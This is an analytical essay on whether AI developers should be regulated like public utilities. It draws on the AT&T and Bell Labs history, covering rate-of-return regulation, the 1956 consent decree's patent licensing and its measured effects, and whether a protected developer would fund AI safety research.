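Rate-of-return regulation could help AI safety by letting a developer recover the cost of safety testing through its prices. A developer in a competitive market that spends an extra $1 billion on testing may have to accept lower profits or charge more than its competitors. A regulated developer with a protected market could add the $1 billion to its operating costs. In the example above, allowed revenue would rise from $28 billion to $29 billion and the price from $2.00 to about $2.07 per million tokens. The developer would lose nothing by doing the tests, unless the higher price drove customers away.

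An AI developer regulated this way would earn a return on chips reserved for safety tests, but not on the cost of outside experts hired to look for dangerous behaviour. It would therefore have a reason to prefer safety work that enlarged its rate base, and the cheapest effective test might be the least attractive to it.

The developer could also label ordinary product development as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions reliably may make it safer, but it also makes it easier to sell. Suppose a $3 billion research programme serves the regulated model and an unregulated drug-discovery business equally. If the developer charges the full cost to safety, customers of the regulated model pay $1.5 billion towards the other business. The developer could also charge to safety the full cost of computers that run safety tests for part of the week and train new products for the rest.

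A regulator would need to take particular care with a shared safety laboratory. If a parent company charged its AI subsidiary a fixed percentage of revenue for safety research, the fee would grow with sales whether or not the research did. AT&T's 4.5 percent charge to Illinois Bell raised the same issue. The Supreme Court's answer was to find the actual cost and allocate a reasonable share of it, and that would apply here too. The regulator would also need staff able to check the company's claims. In a 1971 FCC statement, a commissioner asked Congress for enough money to work continuously on the harder parts of telephone regulation. Staff who understood AI training would be harder to find than telephone accountants, and the companies they regulated would want to hire them.

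A regulator could approve every dollar of a developer's testing programme and still not know whether the model was safe, because even accurate accounts would only show that the developer had spent the money.

### Would price controls slow AI down?

Goldstein and Salib think that utility-style control of prices and quality would be a mistake even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly. The government would then, they argue, either set quality standards for a company it has approved or choose among companies that promise to meet its specifications. Either way, someone must decide in advance what a good product looks like. Leading AI researchers disagree deeply about what will work next, so Goldstein and Salib would let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail.

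They support this with a theory for which the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the 2025 Nobel Prize. It holds that companies innovate most when they face enough competition to keep them working but can still profit for a while from what they invent. Goldstein and Salib see something close to this in AI today. About four companies lead, and others release models of similar quality some months later, often for free. The leaders can therefore charge high prices for their newest models, which rewards invention, but not for long. Goldstein and Salib advise governments to do "nothing, at least for now" about market power, but want them to regulate AI's dangers.

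Supporters of utility regulation argue that it can also help industries grow. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) compares foundation models with electric infrastructure. Sitaraman argues that utility law often aimed to speed up an industry's growth, and that reliable service at fair prices encouraged the businesses that depended on it to invest. In a statement to the Senate, Sitaraman added that monopoly and oligopoly can discourage investment and innovation. On this view, Goldstein and Salib count the inventions that price controls might prevent the developer from making, but leave out those that high prices might prevent its customers from making.

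The reply is partly persuasive, but it supports some utility rules better than others. Sitaraman stresses that utility regulation never had a single design, so people can defend it without defending a fixed price per token. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* describes how railways once gave favoured customers such as Standard Oil secret rebates of up to 50 percent, until regulators required standard accounts and more open rate schedules. Rules like these would let a customer see whether a competitor was getting a better deal, without requiring the regulator to forecast the cost of a token.

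Telephone history also partly supports the sceptics. In 1996 Congress made local telephone companies lease parts of their networks to competitors at low regulated prices. Nuechterlein and Shelanski, who both worked at the FCC in the years that followed, write that this weakened the incentive to invest for both the old companies and the new ones. Lasting competition came from mobile and cable companies that built their own networks. The comparison with a cap on what an AI developer charges its users is loose, because the 1996 rules regulated prices charged to competitors rather than to the public.

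Goldstein and Salib's case for leaving prices alone depends on competitors catching up quickly. A government that repeated the AT&T bargain might remove those competitors, for example by letting the leading developers merge or by restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If it then left prices alone, customers would face a monopoly that the government had helped create. Their argument therefore supports refusing to grant a company a protected position at least as strongly as it supports leaving a protected company's prices alone.

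## What did the 1956 decree require, and did free patents spread innovation?

A state commission could keep some of Western Electric's profit out of telephone bills, but price regulation did not change one source of AT&T's power, the Bell companies' purchases of equipment from Western Electric. To try to change this, the Justice Department sued AT&T and Western Electric on 14 January 1949 for monopolising the manufacture, distribution and sale of telephone equipment.

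### A lawsuit to separate Western Electric

Western Electric made more than 90 percent of the country's telecommunications equipment. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes how the government also objected to AT&T's use of its patents. AT&T had allegedly threatened other telephone companies with patent suits unless they took its licences, and had refused to let the telegraph industry use its basic patents on the vacuum tube. In 1934 the FCC found that the Bell System owned or controlled 9,255 patents but used fewer than half of them.

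The government asked the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies. AT&T would have had to buy its telephone equipment by competitive bidding and license all its patents at reasonable royalties. AT&T denied the charges. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, AT&T also argued that an earlier antitrust suit over its patent licences with radio manufacturers had already settled the matter in 1932.

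The court never had to decide the case, largely because of the Defense Department. Bell Labs had worked on radar during the Second World War, and the Bell System now ran Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. With the Defense Department's support, AT&T got the case frozen in early 1952 on the grounds that the country needed the company for the war in Korea. After Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, AT&T lobbied the government to drop the case.

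Attorney General Herbert Brownell instead asked AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". In June 1954 the company sent him a list whose only major concession was to license its patents at reasonable royalties. Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson wrote to Brownell that separating Western Electric from the Bell System would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation".

Stanley Barnes, who later signed the decree for the government, had little faith in AT&T's offer. In May 1954 he called licences at reasonable rates "only good window dressing", because Western Electric was already too far ahead for competitors to catch up. (Watzinger and colleagues describe Barnes as the presiding judge, but the judge was Thomas Meaney.) In December 1955 the Justice Department nevertheless told AT&T that it was ready to consider a decree like the one the company had proposed. Meaney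 signed the decree on 24 January 1956.

Investors seem to have anticipated the outcome. In early 1954 AT&T's shares rose about 11 percent more than expected from the performance of other large companies' shares. Much of the rise came in March, when Brownell met AT&T's managers to discuss a settlement. The decree itself had no lasting effect on the share price.

Antitrust officials called the decree a "major victory". A House antitrust subcommittee began investigating it in 1957 and concluded in 1959 that it was "devoid of merit and ineffective". The subcommittee objected mainly that AT&T had kept Western Electric, which remained the Bell System's exclusive supplier. It blamed the outcome on Brownell's lack of interest in pursuing AT&T and on the Defense Department's lobbying. Barnes defended the settlement, arguing that confining AT&T to regulated business was enough to prevent excessive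 prices and stop it from shutting out other suppliers.

### The terms of the decree

The 1956 decree's requirement to license patents for free was narrower than short accounts usually state. They say it covered all of AT&T's existing patents. In the full text, which Western Electric reprinted in a company handbook in the 1960s, the requirement depends on the B-2 agreements of 1932, in which AT&T had exchanged patent licences with General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse.

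| Bell System patents | Terms for General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse | Terms for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Issued before 24 January 1956 and included in the B-2 exchange | Reasonable royalties, or free if the company licensed its own older patents to AT&T for free | Free |
| All other existing patents, and all future ones | Reasonable royalties | Reasonable royalties |

The government therefore got more on patents than it had asked for in 1949, when it wanted only licences at reasonable royalties. AT&T had some time to prepare. Patents issued after the decree could still earn royalties, and in the first half of 1955 Bell's applications began to move through the patent office more slowly than other companies' applications. Watzinger and colleagues interpret this as deliberate delay.

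Anyone could apply for a licence and use it to make any kind of equipment. In return, AT&T could ask for licences, also at reasonable royalties, to any of the applicant's patents that were useful in telephone service. If the two sides could not agree on a royalty within 90 days, either could ask the court to set one, and each had to justify the figure it proposed. An applicant later asked the court to set royalties for patents on modems, which let computers send data over telephone lines.

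A patent often leaves out much of what a manufacturer needs to know, so the decree also covered technical information. AT&T had to give American licensees the drawings and specifications for equipment that Western Electric made for the Bell System. It could charge them for the cost of collecting and copying the material and for a reasonable share of the development costs. For national security reasons, the government could restrict what AT&T handed over.

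Under the line-of-business limit, AT&T could offer only communications services whose charges were subject to public regulation, with a few exceptions such as government work and advertising in telephone directories. Western Electric had three years to stop making types of equipment that the Bell companies did not use, except artificial larynxes. AT&T, then a $14 billion company, also agreed to sell the subsidiary Westrex, according to Broadcasting Telecasting. Westrex specialised in sound recording equipment for films and had sales of $16 million in 1955.

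Because the decree tied the limit to regulation, the government could ask the court to change the terms if a substantial number of states stopped regulating telephone charges. The drafters did not foresee that computers would make it hard to say what counted as a communications service, which later caused trouble.

The decree barred Western Electric from obliging independent telephone companies to buy only from it, and allowed the government to ask the court to make Western Electric sell to them on equal terms. But it did not require the Bell operating companies to take bids from other manufacturers, so a manufacturer that used Bell's patents to build a better telephone switch still had no right to compete for Bell's orders.

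### Counting citations

Watzinger and colleagues count 7,820 free patents, or 1.3 percent of all unexpired US patents, using a list from the House subcommittee's hearings. About 42 percent of the patents were mainly useful for making telephone and telegraph equipment. The other 58 percent were mainly useful in other industries, because Bell Labs had done so much wartime work and basic science. Before the decree, companies had typically paid AT&T 1 to 6 percent of a product's net selling price for a licence.

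The economists counted patent citations to find out whether free access led to new inventions. An inventor who builds on a patented idea has to cite the earlier patent, even if it is free to use. Citations are an imperfect measure because patent examiners add some of them and many useful products never lead to a patent, but they are available for every year since 1947.

Patents attract fewer citations as they age, so a simple before-and-after count would not work. The economists instead compared each Bell patent with other companies' patents from the same year and technology class that had received the same number of citations before 1949. They used only Bell patents issued before the lawsuit began, in case the suit had changed what Bell chose to patent. This left 4,533 Bell patents and 70,180 comparison patents.

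From 1949 to 1954 the two groups received citations at almost the same rate. From 1955, when other companies could have known that a settlement was likely, the Bell patents received more. Without the decree, a thousand of these Bell patents would have received about 115 citations a year from other companies between 1955 and 1960. They received about 135, an increase of 17 percent. By the end of 1960 many of the patents had expired and the gap had closed.

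The 17 percent comes from the 2017 working paper. The abstract of the published version, by Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), gives no percentage and reports a "lasting increase in innovation" outside telecommunications. In *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (2021), three of the same economists, Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, reran the published analysis without the transistor patents, and their figures also work out at about 17 percent. An earlier draft, *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, put the increase in citations at 7 percent, so the exact size seems to depend a good deal on the method.

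The effect was also modest in absolute terms. If it was the same for all 7,820 patents, the decree produced about 940 extra citations, or roughly one for every eight patents. Watzinger and colleagues valued the additional inventions at up to $5.7 billion in 2017 dollars, and the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) gives $5.8 billion for the published version. Both figures are upper limits because they rest on the assumption that nobody would have made any of these inventions without free access to Bell's patents.

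Two further comparisons make it less likely that citations rose because other events in the mid-1950s had made Bell's technology more popular. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse did not get the free licences, and the telephone company ITT already shared patents with Bell. Citations from these four companies did not rise, although they made up 12 percent of all citations to Bell's patents, enough to show a change. Several well-known scientists left Bell Labs in these years, so the economists also checked whether former employees had taken its ideas elsewhere. Citations from people with ties to Bell fell, while citations from everyone else rose.

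Young and small inventors produced about 70 percent of the increase, although they made only a third of the citations. The economists counted a company or individual as young and small if it had first applied for a patent less than ten years earlier and had fewer than ten patents before 1949. This group's citations rose by 32 percent, while those of larger and older companies rose by 6 percent, too little to distinguish from no change. A plausible reason is that Bell had preferred to trade licences before 1956, and new companies, unlike large manufacturers, usually had no patents to offer in exchange.

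Watzinger and colleagues also argue that the decree raised American innovation permanently. In narrow technology fields that contained at least one of the free patents, other companies applied for about 25 percent more patents in the first five years than in similar fields without one, and the gap kept growing after 1960. This evidence is weaker than the citation counts because the gap began to open in 1953, the year before AT&T offered any licences in the settlement talks, so the decree cannot have started it. Bell may have held patents in fields that were about to grow quickly anyway.

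### No increase in telephone equipment

Telephone equipment, the subject of the lawsuit, was the one field in which free patents made almost no difference. The economists sorted the citing patents by how likely companies were to use them in making telephone equipment. Nearly all the extra citations came from patents unrelated to it, in industries such as measuring instruments, audio and video equipment, and motor vehicles. Young and small companies, which responded most strongly in other fields, showed no clear increase in citations in telecommunications.

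The most likely explanation is that Bell bought its equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric. AT&T's operating companies owned or controlled about 85 percent of local telephone facilities. They also refused to connect telephones that Western Electric had not made, so outside manufacturers could not sell directly to the public either. Those manufacturers were left with the independent telephone companies, a much smaller market. A witness told the House subcommittee that permission to use the patents was useless with "no market in which you can sell the product".

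Economists use the term foreclosure when a firm uses its control of one market to shut competitors out of a connected one. Watzinger and colleagues infer foreclosure here from the difference between industries, not from observing manufacturers that gave up. This assumes that, without foreclosure, free patents would have helped telephone equipment about as much as other fields. They considered whether telephone technology had run out of good ideas by 1956, but Bell's own patenting in the field showed no sign of slowing.

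This result supports the House subcommittee's view over Barnes's. Confining AT&T to regulated services may have kept it out of other industries, but it did nothing to open the industry it was already in. Watzinger and colleagues conclude that compulsory licensing cannot end foreclosure unless a government also changes the structure of the market. Licences alone were not enough under the decree, but we can't tell from it how well they would have worked if AT&T had also had to take competitive bids, as the government originally proposed.

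### The transistor licences of 1952

AT&T began licensing its most important invention, the transistor, to other companies before the decree. Three Bell Labs physicists built the first working transistor in 1947. A transistor switches and amplifies electric current, which until then had required bulky vacuum tubes that often burned out. In 1952 AT&T offered licences for its transistor patents to any company that would pay a $25,000 advance on royalties. AT&T cut the royalty from 5 percent of the transistor's selling price in 1950 to 2 percent in 1953. Hearing aids were exempt, in memory of Alexander Graham Bell's work for deaf people.

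The company also taught its licensees. In April 1952 more than 100 people from almost 40 companies attended a nine-day course at which Bell's engineers explained how to make transistors, and over 30 companies then took licences. Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, attended for Centralab. Bell also published the course material in books that became known as "Ma Bell's cookbook". Sony, then a struggling young firm, applied for a licence in 1953, and its 1957 pocket radio sold more than 1.5 million units.

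AT&T offered these licences voluntarily, but in the middle of an antitrust case. Its managers were reluctant to draw attention to the company's market power by charging high prices. Some Bell engineers favoured licensing because they expected to learn from what other companies did with the device. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later credited the 1949 lawsuit with allowing the independent American semiconductor industry "to really get started". As with the Kingsbury Commitment, the threat of a court order may have produced much of the change before any order existed.

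Nagler and colleagues used the same matching method to measure the effect for 72 transistor patents. Citations from other companies rose by about 135 percent relative to the comparison patents. They rose both in the transistor's own field and in unrelated technologies, but again not in telecommunications.

Companies that had attended Bell's courses increased their citations about sixfold. They had chosen to attend, or Bell had chosen them, so they would probably have used the transistor more than other companies anyway. Two-thirds of the total increase came from companies that had not attended. Even those that had neither attended nor taken one of the first licences roughly doubled their citations. Direct teaching seems to have helped a great deal, but inventors could also make considerable progress with the patents and published books.

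When the 1956 decree made the transistor patents free, citations to them did not rise any further. Nagler and colleagues conclude that access mattered more than price. But the royalty fell only from 2 percent to zero, and the oldest transistor patents were starting to become outdated by then. This is good evidence that a low, standard royalty can work about as well as a free licence, but we can learn little from it about high royalties.

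The transistor is also hard to generalise from. Nagler and colleagues acknowledge that nothing else from the period was really comparable, not even the RCA television patent in their comparison group. To check the result, they compared citations to the same transistor patents from inside and outside telecommunications, and again found a large rise only outside. They could not tell whether the licences led to inventions that would otherwise never have existed or only sped up inventions that would have come later anyway.

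### Would a company still do research if it had to share the results?

Critics of compulsory licensing usually object that it discourages future inventions. A company pays for research partly because a patent lets it charge others for the results. If it expects the government to give those results away, it may spend the money on something else. A policy that spreads existing technology quickly could therefore leave the country with less technology in twenty years than it would otherwise have had.

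Bell's own follow-on work did decline. A thousand of its older patents received about 13 citations a year from newer Bell patents, compared with the roughly 19 they would have received without the decree. This drop of about six citations, or nearly a third, was much smaller than the gain of 20 citations from other companies. Watzinger and colleagues estimate that total citations rose, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker than for the increase from other companies.

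Bell did not cut its research overall. AT&T spent a steady 0.5 percent of its operating revenue on research from 1949 to 1960, and that revenue more than doubled from 1950 to 1960. The staff of Bell Labs grew from 6,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1955 and 15,000 in 1965. Bell's patent count grew slightly more slowly than Watzinger and colleagues would have expected from trends in the same fields. The clearest change was that a larger share of its patents covered technology for the telephone business, the only one the decree still allowed it.

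However, AT&T had unusually little to lose from giving up its patents. It earned its money from telephone service, and rate-of-return regulation let it recover its costs from customers. The free patents covered inventions it had already made, and new ones could still earn royalties at rates not much different from before. A company that depended on selling its technology, and had to give away future inventions too, would have far more reason to cut back on research. The Bell case is therefore good evidence that compulsory licensing doesn't always destroy research, but only weak evidence that harsher or repeated licensing would be safe.

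It is even harder to know how other companies reacted. Theoretical work that Watzinger and colleagues discuss suggests that compulsory licensing lets more firms compete to lead an industry but makes leadership less profitable, because each leader loses its position sooner. This loss of profitability was largely missing in 1956 because AT&T was the only company that had to license these patents, and it was not selling products in the industries that benefited. A general rule that took patents from every successful company could turn out quite differently.

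Research on other patents suggests the gains vary widely. Watzinger and colleagues cite one study that found a 50 percent increase in follow-on inventions after courts struck patents down, and another that found gene patents had no effect. Patents that end up in court are probably more valuable than most, which may explain part of the difference.

Xerox is a useful comparison because it sold copiers in the same market that its patents covered. The economist Robin Mamrak studied the compulsory licensing of those patents and found that it increased innovation, mainly among Japanese competitors, which began developing smaller desktop copiers. Other companies could evidently compete with Xerox, which did not own the offices that bought copiers. AT&T, by contrast, owned the companies that bought most telephone equipment.

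A government that made an AI developer share its technology could therefore expect the most benefit in industries where the developer did not control access to customers. A new company could use the technology in a factory or a hospital without the developer's permission to reach a buyer. The new company would gain less if the developer also owned the cloud service, phone or office software through which people used AI, and could favour its own products there. In those markets, the government would also need to make sure that new companies could reach customers.

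## Did the protected monopoly make Bell Labs possible?

Bell Labs, which later invented the transistor, began work on 1 January 1925. AT&T and Western Electric each owned half of it. It sold nothing to the public, and apart from government contracts, nearly all its money came from other Bell companies.

### Who paid for the research

Physics Today's *Bell Labs executives express concern over antitrust suit* (1976) gives the laboratory's income for 1975:

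| Source | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Western Electric | 320.2 | 48.8% |
| AT&T | 223.5 | 34.1% |
| Operating companies, paying directly | 62.5 | 9.5% |
| Government | 49.5 | 7.5% |
| Other | 0.8 | 0.1% |
| Total | 656.5 | 100% |

The total was close to the $710 million that the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds scientific research, had for 1976. Bell Labs employed almost 16,000 people, including 481 physicists with doctorates, about one in forty of all physics PhDs in the United States.

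Western Electric paid for the design of particular products, such as a new switch. AT&T paid for all the research, mostly with fees it charged the operating companies under licence contracts. The money for these fees came from local telephone customers. In a 1985 report, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, put the fee at up to 2.5 percent of an operating company's revenue. About 30 percent of the fees went to research and systems engineering, the planning of the network as a whole. A customer with a $20 bill therefore paid up to 50 cents to AT&T, about 15 cents of it for this work.

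Bruce Hannay, the vice-president for research, told Physics Today that the factory didn't pay instead because nobody could say how much of a physics programme belonged in the price of a particular piece of equipment, and trying to work it out could become "an endless problem". The operating companies had little say over how AT&T spent their fees and could not withdraw. Some state commissions objected and kept part of the fee out of telephone rates because they thought the research didn't benefit customers in their state.

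Research was a small part of what Bell Labs did. Noll, who worked there as an engineer in the 1960s, writes in *Memories* (2015) that it took up about 6 percent of the staff and 12 percent of the budget. In the mid-1960s, the Bell System spent about 2.8 percent of its revenue on research and development, but only 0.3 percent on research alone. Gertner writes in *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (2026) that by the early 1980s the laboratory had about 25,000 employees and a budget of $2 billion a year. If research took 10 percent of that budget, the Office of Technology Assessment's figure, it cost about $200 million a year. Most of that went to applied research on known problems, and the rest to basic research, which had no commercial aim.

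Military work rose and fell. It brought in 30 percent of the laboratory's income in 1971 but only 2 percent in 1976.

### Did the government require it?

The government never made running a great laboratory a condition of AT&T's telephone monopoly, although a popular version of this history says it did. The law professor Tim Wu, in *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years* (2010), writes that AT&T was "never formally required" to run Bell Labs as a research laboratory. Under the 1956 decree, the company had to license its patents, but it could have closed its physics department without violating the decree. John Mayo, a later president of Bell Labs, told Gertner that one could only speculate about why earlier managers had invested so much in "the unknown".

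Regulators did make the research easy to pay for. Once they accepted the licence fee as a cost of telephone service, AT&T could recover it from customers whether or not the research produced anything useful. Wu compares the arrangement to a tax on Americans that paid for basic science, and says people saw the science as partly making up for AT&T's privileges.

AT&T also used Bell Labs to defend those privileges. In 1974 the laboratory's president, William Baker, told a Senate subcommittee that "disintegration of the Bell System will destroy Bell Laboratories". AT&T therefore had a political reason to keep Bell Labs impressive, but no regulator could have complained if the company had dropped a particular line of research.

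### The transistor, from research to manufacture

Much of modern electronics goes back to work at Bell Labs. Gerald Pearson, hired during the Depression, worked on the solar cell. Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie wrote Unix, an operating system that many personal computers still depend on. AT&T could not sell computers that ran Unix until 1984, when the limit on which lines of business it could enter ended.

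In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon published information theory, which measures information in bits and gives the most that a noisy channel can carry:

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

*C* is the capacity in bits per second, *B* is the range of frequencies the channel carries, and *S*/*N* is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. A telephone line with a range of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as powerful as the noise can carry at most about 30,000 bits per second, no matter how good the equipment at each end is.

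The transistor came out of a failed attempt by William Shockley's group to build an amplifier in which an electric field would control the current through a semiconductor, a material that conducts better than glass but worse than metal. According to *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* (2010), a letter to Physics Today by the historian Michael Riordan, when John Bardeen joined in early 1946, Shockley asked him to find out why the design had failed. Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped on the surface were blocking the field. Managers encouraged him and Walter Brattain to study those electrons as a problem in basic physics, and in November 1947 an accidental discovery led them to the first working transistor.

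This device used germanium, a rare material that performed poorly at high temperatures. In the early 1950s Bell Labs asked Morris Tanenbaum to try making transistors from a better material, such as silicon. After months of frustration, he returned to the laboratory one evening and melted thin aluminium wires through the surface of a tiny piece of layered silicon that his metallurgy colleagues had prepared with controlled impurities. "It should be a cinch to make," he wrote in his notebook on 17 March 1955.

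Moving inventions from the laboratory to the factory was a separate problem. Mervin Kelly, who ran Bell Labs in the 1950s, placed groups of its engineers inside Western Electric plants, including the one in Allentown, Pennsylvania, that made transistors. Hearing aids were the first products to use transistors, followed by military equipment and the telephone network, and then small radios and computers.

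The arrangement worked less well once there were other suppliers. Noll recalls that Allentown's transistors eventually cost too much to compete. When Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore founded Intel, they chose not to have a separate research laboratory and put their researchers in the production units.

### What made Bell Labs so productive?

Riordan credits the monopoly with making Bell Labs possible. Because AT&T's income was safe, managers could support risky projects that might not make money for decades, if ever. Kelly could hire Shockley in the 1930s, when most companies and universities had no money to hire physicists. But a company could get such an income without regulated prices. IBM set its own prices, although Riordan points out that it also dominated its market. In 1982 IBM spent $2.05 billion on research and development, or 6 percent of its sales, while AT&T spent $2.13 billion,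 or 3.3 percent. Both put about a tenth of that money into research rather than development. Companies without that kind of market position rarely did basic research. Of 110 American firms with research and development in information technology in 1981, only seven did any.

Another explanation is that the telephone network gave researchers a huge number of practical problems to solve. Arno Penzias, a Nobel laureate at Bell Labs, called it a "problem-rich environment". Engineers had to send calls under oceans, and keep insects, water and marine worms out of cables that had to last for decades. But such problems and a steady income were evidently not enough. Foreign telephone monopolies had both, and Gertner notes that they did not do the kind of research on semiconductors or information theory that Bell did.

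Hannay thought Western Electric, the Bell System's manufacturer, set it apart from foreign telephone systems, most of which belonged to governments and had no factories of their own. He said the British Post Office had to bring together five companies to build a switching system much smaller than Bell's newest one. The comparison supports him, but he was defending the Bell System against a lawsuit that sought to separate Western Electric from it, and the Bell System was also far larger than most foreign networks. Bell Canada's group is a closer match, because it had both a telephone monopoly and a manufacturer, Northern Telecom, and spent a similar share of its research budget on long-term work. Even so, an executive at its laboratory described Bell Labs as unusual in trying to push technology forward as well as exploit it. Owning a factory probably did more to help turn discoveries into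 products than to help researchers make discoveries.

Brian Potter asked in a 2024 essay why nobody simply recreates Bell Labs. The Browser's *Recreating Feet* summarizes his answer as a combination of wartime discoveries and a monopoly that owned its suppliers, under conditions that no longer exist. Hackaday's *What Would It Take To Recreate Bell Labs?* (2024) instead highlights his point that researchers were free to spend years on a subject that interested them. The war helps explain why so many results came in the 1940s and 1950s, when military money was plentiful and physicists had new materials and methods. It doesn't explain why Bell Labs did better than other American laboratories, which could hire from the same pool of physicists. It also doesn't explain Clinton Davisson's Nobel-winning demonstration at Bell Labs in 1927 that electrons behave like waves.

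Patent sharing explains the least, since the transistor and information theory both came before the 1956 decree. The line-of-business limit may have made AT&T more willing to let its scientists publish results it could not sell, which helped attract good people. But Penzias estimated that IBM, which faced competition, published about as many papers per research dollar as Bell Labs.

Bell Labs' managers probably deserve more credit than they get in explanations based on money. Its researchers had less freedom than the legend suggests. Noll writes that the laboratory hired people whose interests already matched its own, ranked them every year and moved those who produced nothing. It cancelled a project on the intelligence of pigeons and stayed out of experimental high-energy physics, although many of the best physicists of the day worked in that field. The protected income also paid for the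 Picturephone, a video telephone that cost more than $500 million to develop and that customers did not want. Noll says the only consumer research was a demonstration at the 1964 World's Fair.

A safe income, whether from regulation or from dominating a market, seems to have been close to necessary for basic research on this scale, but it was certainly not sufficient. The 1984 break-up is a less clear test of this than it might seem, because Noll (1987), in *Bell system R&D activities*, found no major change in staff or funding in the first years afterwards.

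### Inventions that AT&T delayed

A company that can wait decades for an invention to pay off can also delay selling it for just as long. Magnetic recording is the best-documented case. In Paris in 1900, the Danish inventor Valdemar Poulsen showed a machine that recorded sound on a steel wire and could answer a telephone. Clarence Hickman's first task at Bell Labs was to improve it, as he recalled in a letter reproduced in James Brady's *Clarence Hickman #2* (1999). The wire had to run at about six feet per second to record anything useful, so Hickman proposed a thin tape instead.

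His work succeeded. For six months in 1934, people who called Bell Labs heard a recorded greeting and could leave a message, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold*. AT&T did not offer the technology to customers for another 17 years.

The company's executives were afraid that people would make fewer calls if they thought someone might be recording them. One wrote in 1930 that a recording device "would greatly restrict the use of the telephone". They thought businessmen might worry that a recording would be used to dispute a written contract, and that nobody would want to discuss anything improper. Wu, drawing on the historian Mark Clark, writes that AT&T ordered Bell Labs to stop all research on magnetic storage and kept Hickman's work hidden for more than sixty years. The ban may have been less complete, since Recording History's *AT&T's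 Response* says that Bell Labs later found a small market for its tape recorders, although it neglected the steel-tape technology.

AT&T could also stop other companies from selling answering machines, because it controlled what people connected to its lines. For several years, AT&T and the FCC forbade customers to use machines made by anyone else. A company with competitors would have risked losing customers by shelving a good invention. AT&T lost almost nothing by doing so, and from 1936 it offered a more expensive service that forwarded calls to live operators.

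The damage outside telephony is easier to exaggerate. At the Berlin Radio Show in August 1935, AEG showed a recorder that used tape coated with magnetic particles. The Computer History Museum's *1935* describes later versions as better and much cheaper than machines that used steel tape, so Bell's design might have lost to them anyway. American soldiers brought German recorders home after the war. By 1947 Bing Crosby's radio show was using one, according to MIT Technology Review's *Making Steel Speak*, and early computers soon stored data magnetically. The sixty years in Wu's title refer to how long Hickman's work stayed hidden. AT&T held back the answering machine for less than twenty years, and it probably delayed magnetic recording as a whole by even less.

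Wu lists other technologies that AT&T suppressed or was slow to sell, including mobile telephones, fibre optics and fax machines. Not all of these delays had the same cause. Bell Labs had the idea of a cellular network in the late 1940s and began testing one in Chicago in the late 1970s, but Gertner points out that it also faced hard technical and regulatory problems.

AT&T also delayed new equipment because it depreciated its network over 20 to 40 years. If it replaced a $100 million exchange after ten years of a twenty-year life, customers would still owe $50 million for the old one. In a reply to Riordan's letter, the historian Orville Butler (2010) argues that AT&T could pay for basic research partly because it could introduce the results gradually and earn an adequate return on each. Its products stayed in production for about 20 years in the 1950s, but for only about six months by 1996,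 after more than a decade of competition. Butler adds that the new products were increasingly small improvements on old ones. If he is right, a government could not have had the basic research without accepting some of the delay.

### Would a protected AI developer pay for safety research?

Frontier AI developers already fund much of their research from profits and investors' money, without a protected market, so the case for copying Bell Labs is weak for AI research in general. It is stronger for work that investors have little reason to fund, such as a long study of how models might deceive their users, because any competitor could read and apply the results.

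A monopoly would have somewhat more reason to pay for that study. The Office of Technology Assessment cites the economist Richard Nelson's argument that research often produces useful results in unexpected places, so a company with many activities can use more of what it discovers. A developer that served the whole market would also keep the benefits it now shares with competitors. But it would no longer need a reputation for safety to win customers from them, and losing that incentive could easily matter more.

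AT&T's spending suggests that a similar AI monopoly might fund only a modest amount of research. If the imaginary AI developer from the pricing example, with revenue of $28 billion a year, spent 0.3 percent of it on research, as the Bell System did in the 1960s, its research budget would be $84 million. Even that much spending might be hard to defend inside the company. Corneliussen (2013), in *Is legendary Bell Labs the US's "gold standard for innovation"?*, quotes the Nobel laureate Douglas Osheroff, who worked at Bell Labs, as saying that AT&T's leaders questioned whether the Bell System profited from basic research.

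The subject of the research matters at least as much as the amount. AT&T paid for decades of work on better cables and switches, but for years it kept the answering machine off the market because it feared people would make fewer calls. An AI developer would probably be glad to fund research that made its models more reliable. It would have much less reason to fund, or publish, a test that might show its best-selling model was unsafe. AT&T's fear turned out to be wrong, but a developer's fear of such a test could be entirely justified.

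A protected AI developer could take its time testing a model before release, and some people who worry about AI might welcome even a twenty-year delay. But AT&T delayed inventions that threatened its revenue or its existing equipment, and there is no reason to expect these to be the ones that most endanger the public.

The simplest rule would make the developer spend a minimum share of its revenue on safety research. But the developer could label ordinary product work as safety research, and it would still choose the questions. The government could also require the developer to publish the results. This requirement would have to be explicit, because American law generally lets a company leave a patented invention unused, as *Better, Faster, Cheaper* (2004) explains. Courts have made a few exceptions for health and safety. In 1934, for example, a court let Milwaukee keep running a sewage plant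 that infringed a patent, because closing it would have sent raw sewage into Lake Michigan.

A levy would take the choice of research away from the developer. In *The future of AT&T Bell Labs and telecommunications research*, Noll (1991) proposed a national research institute funded by a tax on the gross revenue of all telephone service providers. He thought it was no longer fair for AT&T to pay for most of the industry's research. If four AI developers each had annual revenue of $28 billion, a 1 percent levy would raise $1.12 billion a year for safety research without giving any of them a monopoly. This removes much of the case for protecting a monopoly in order to pay for research.

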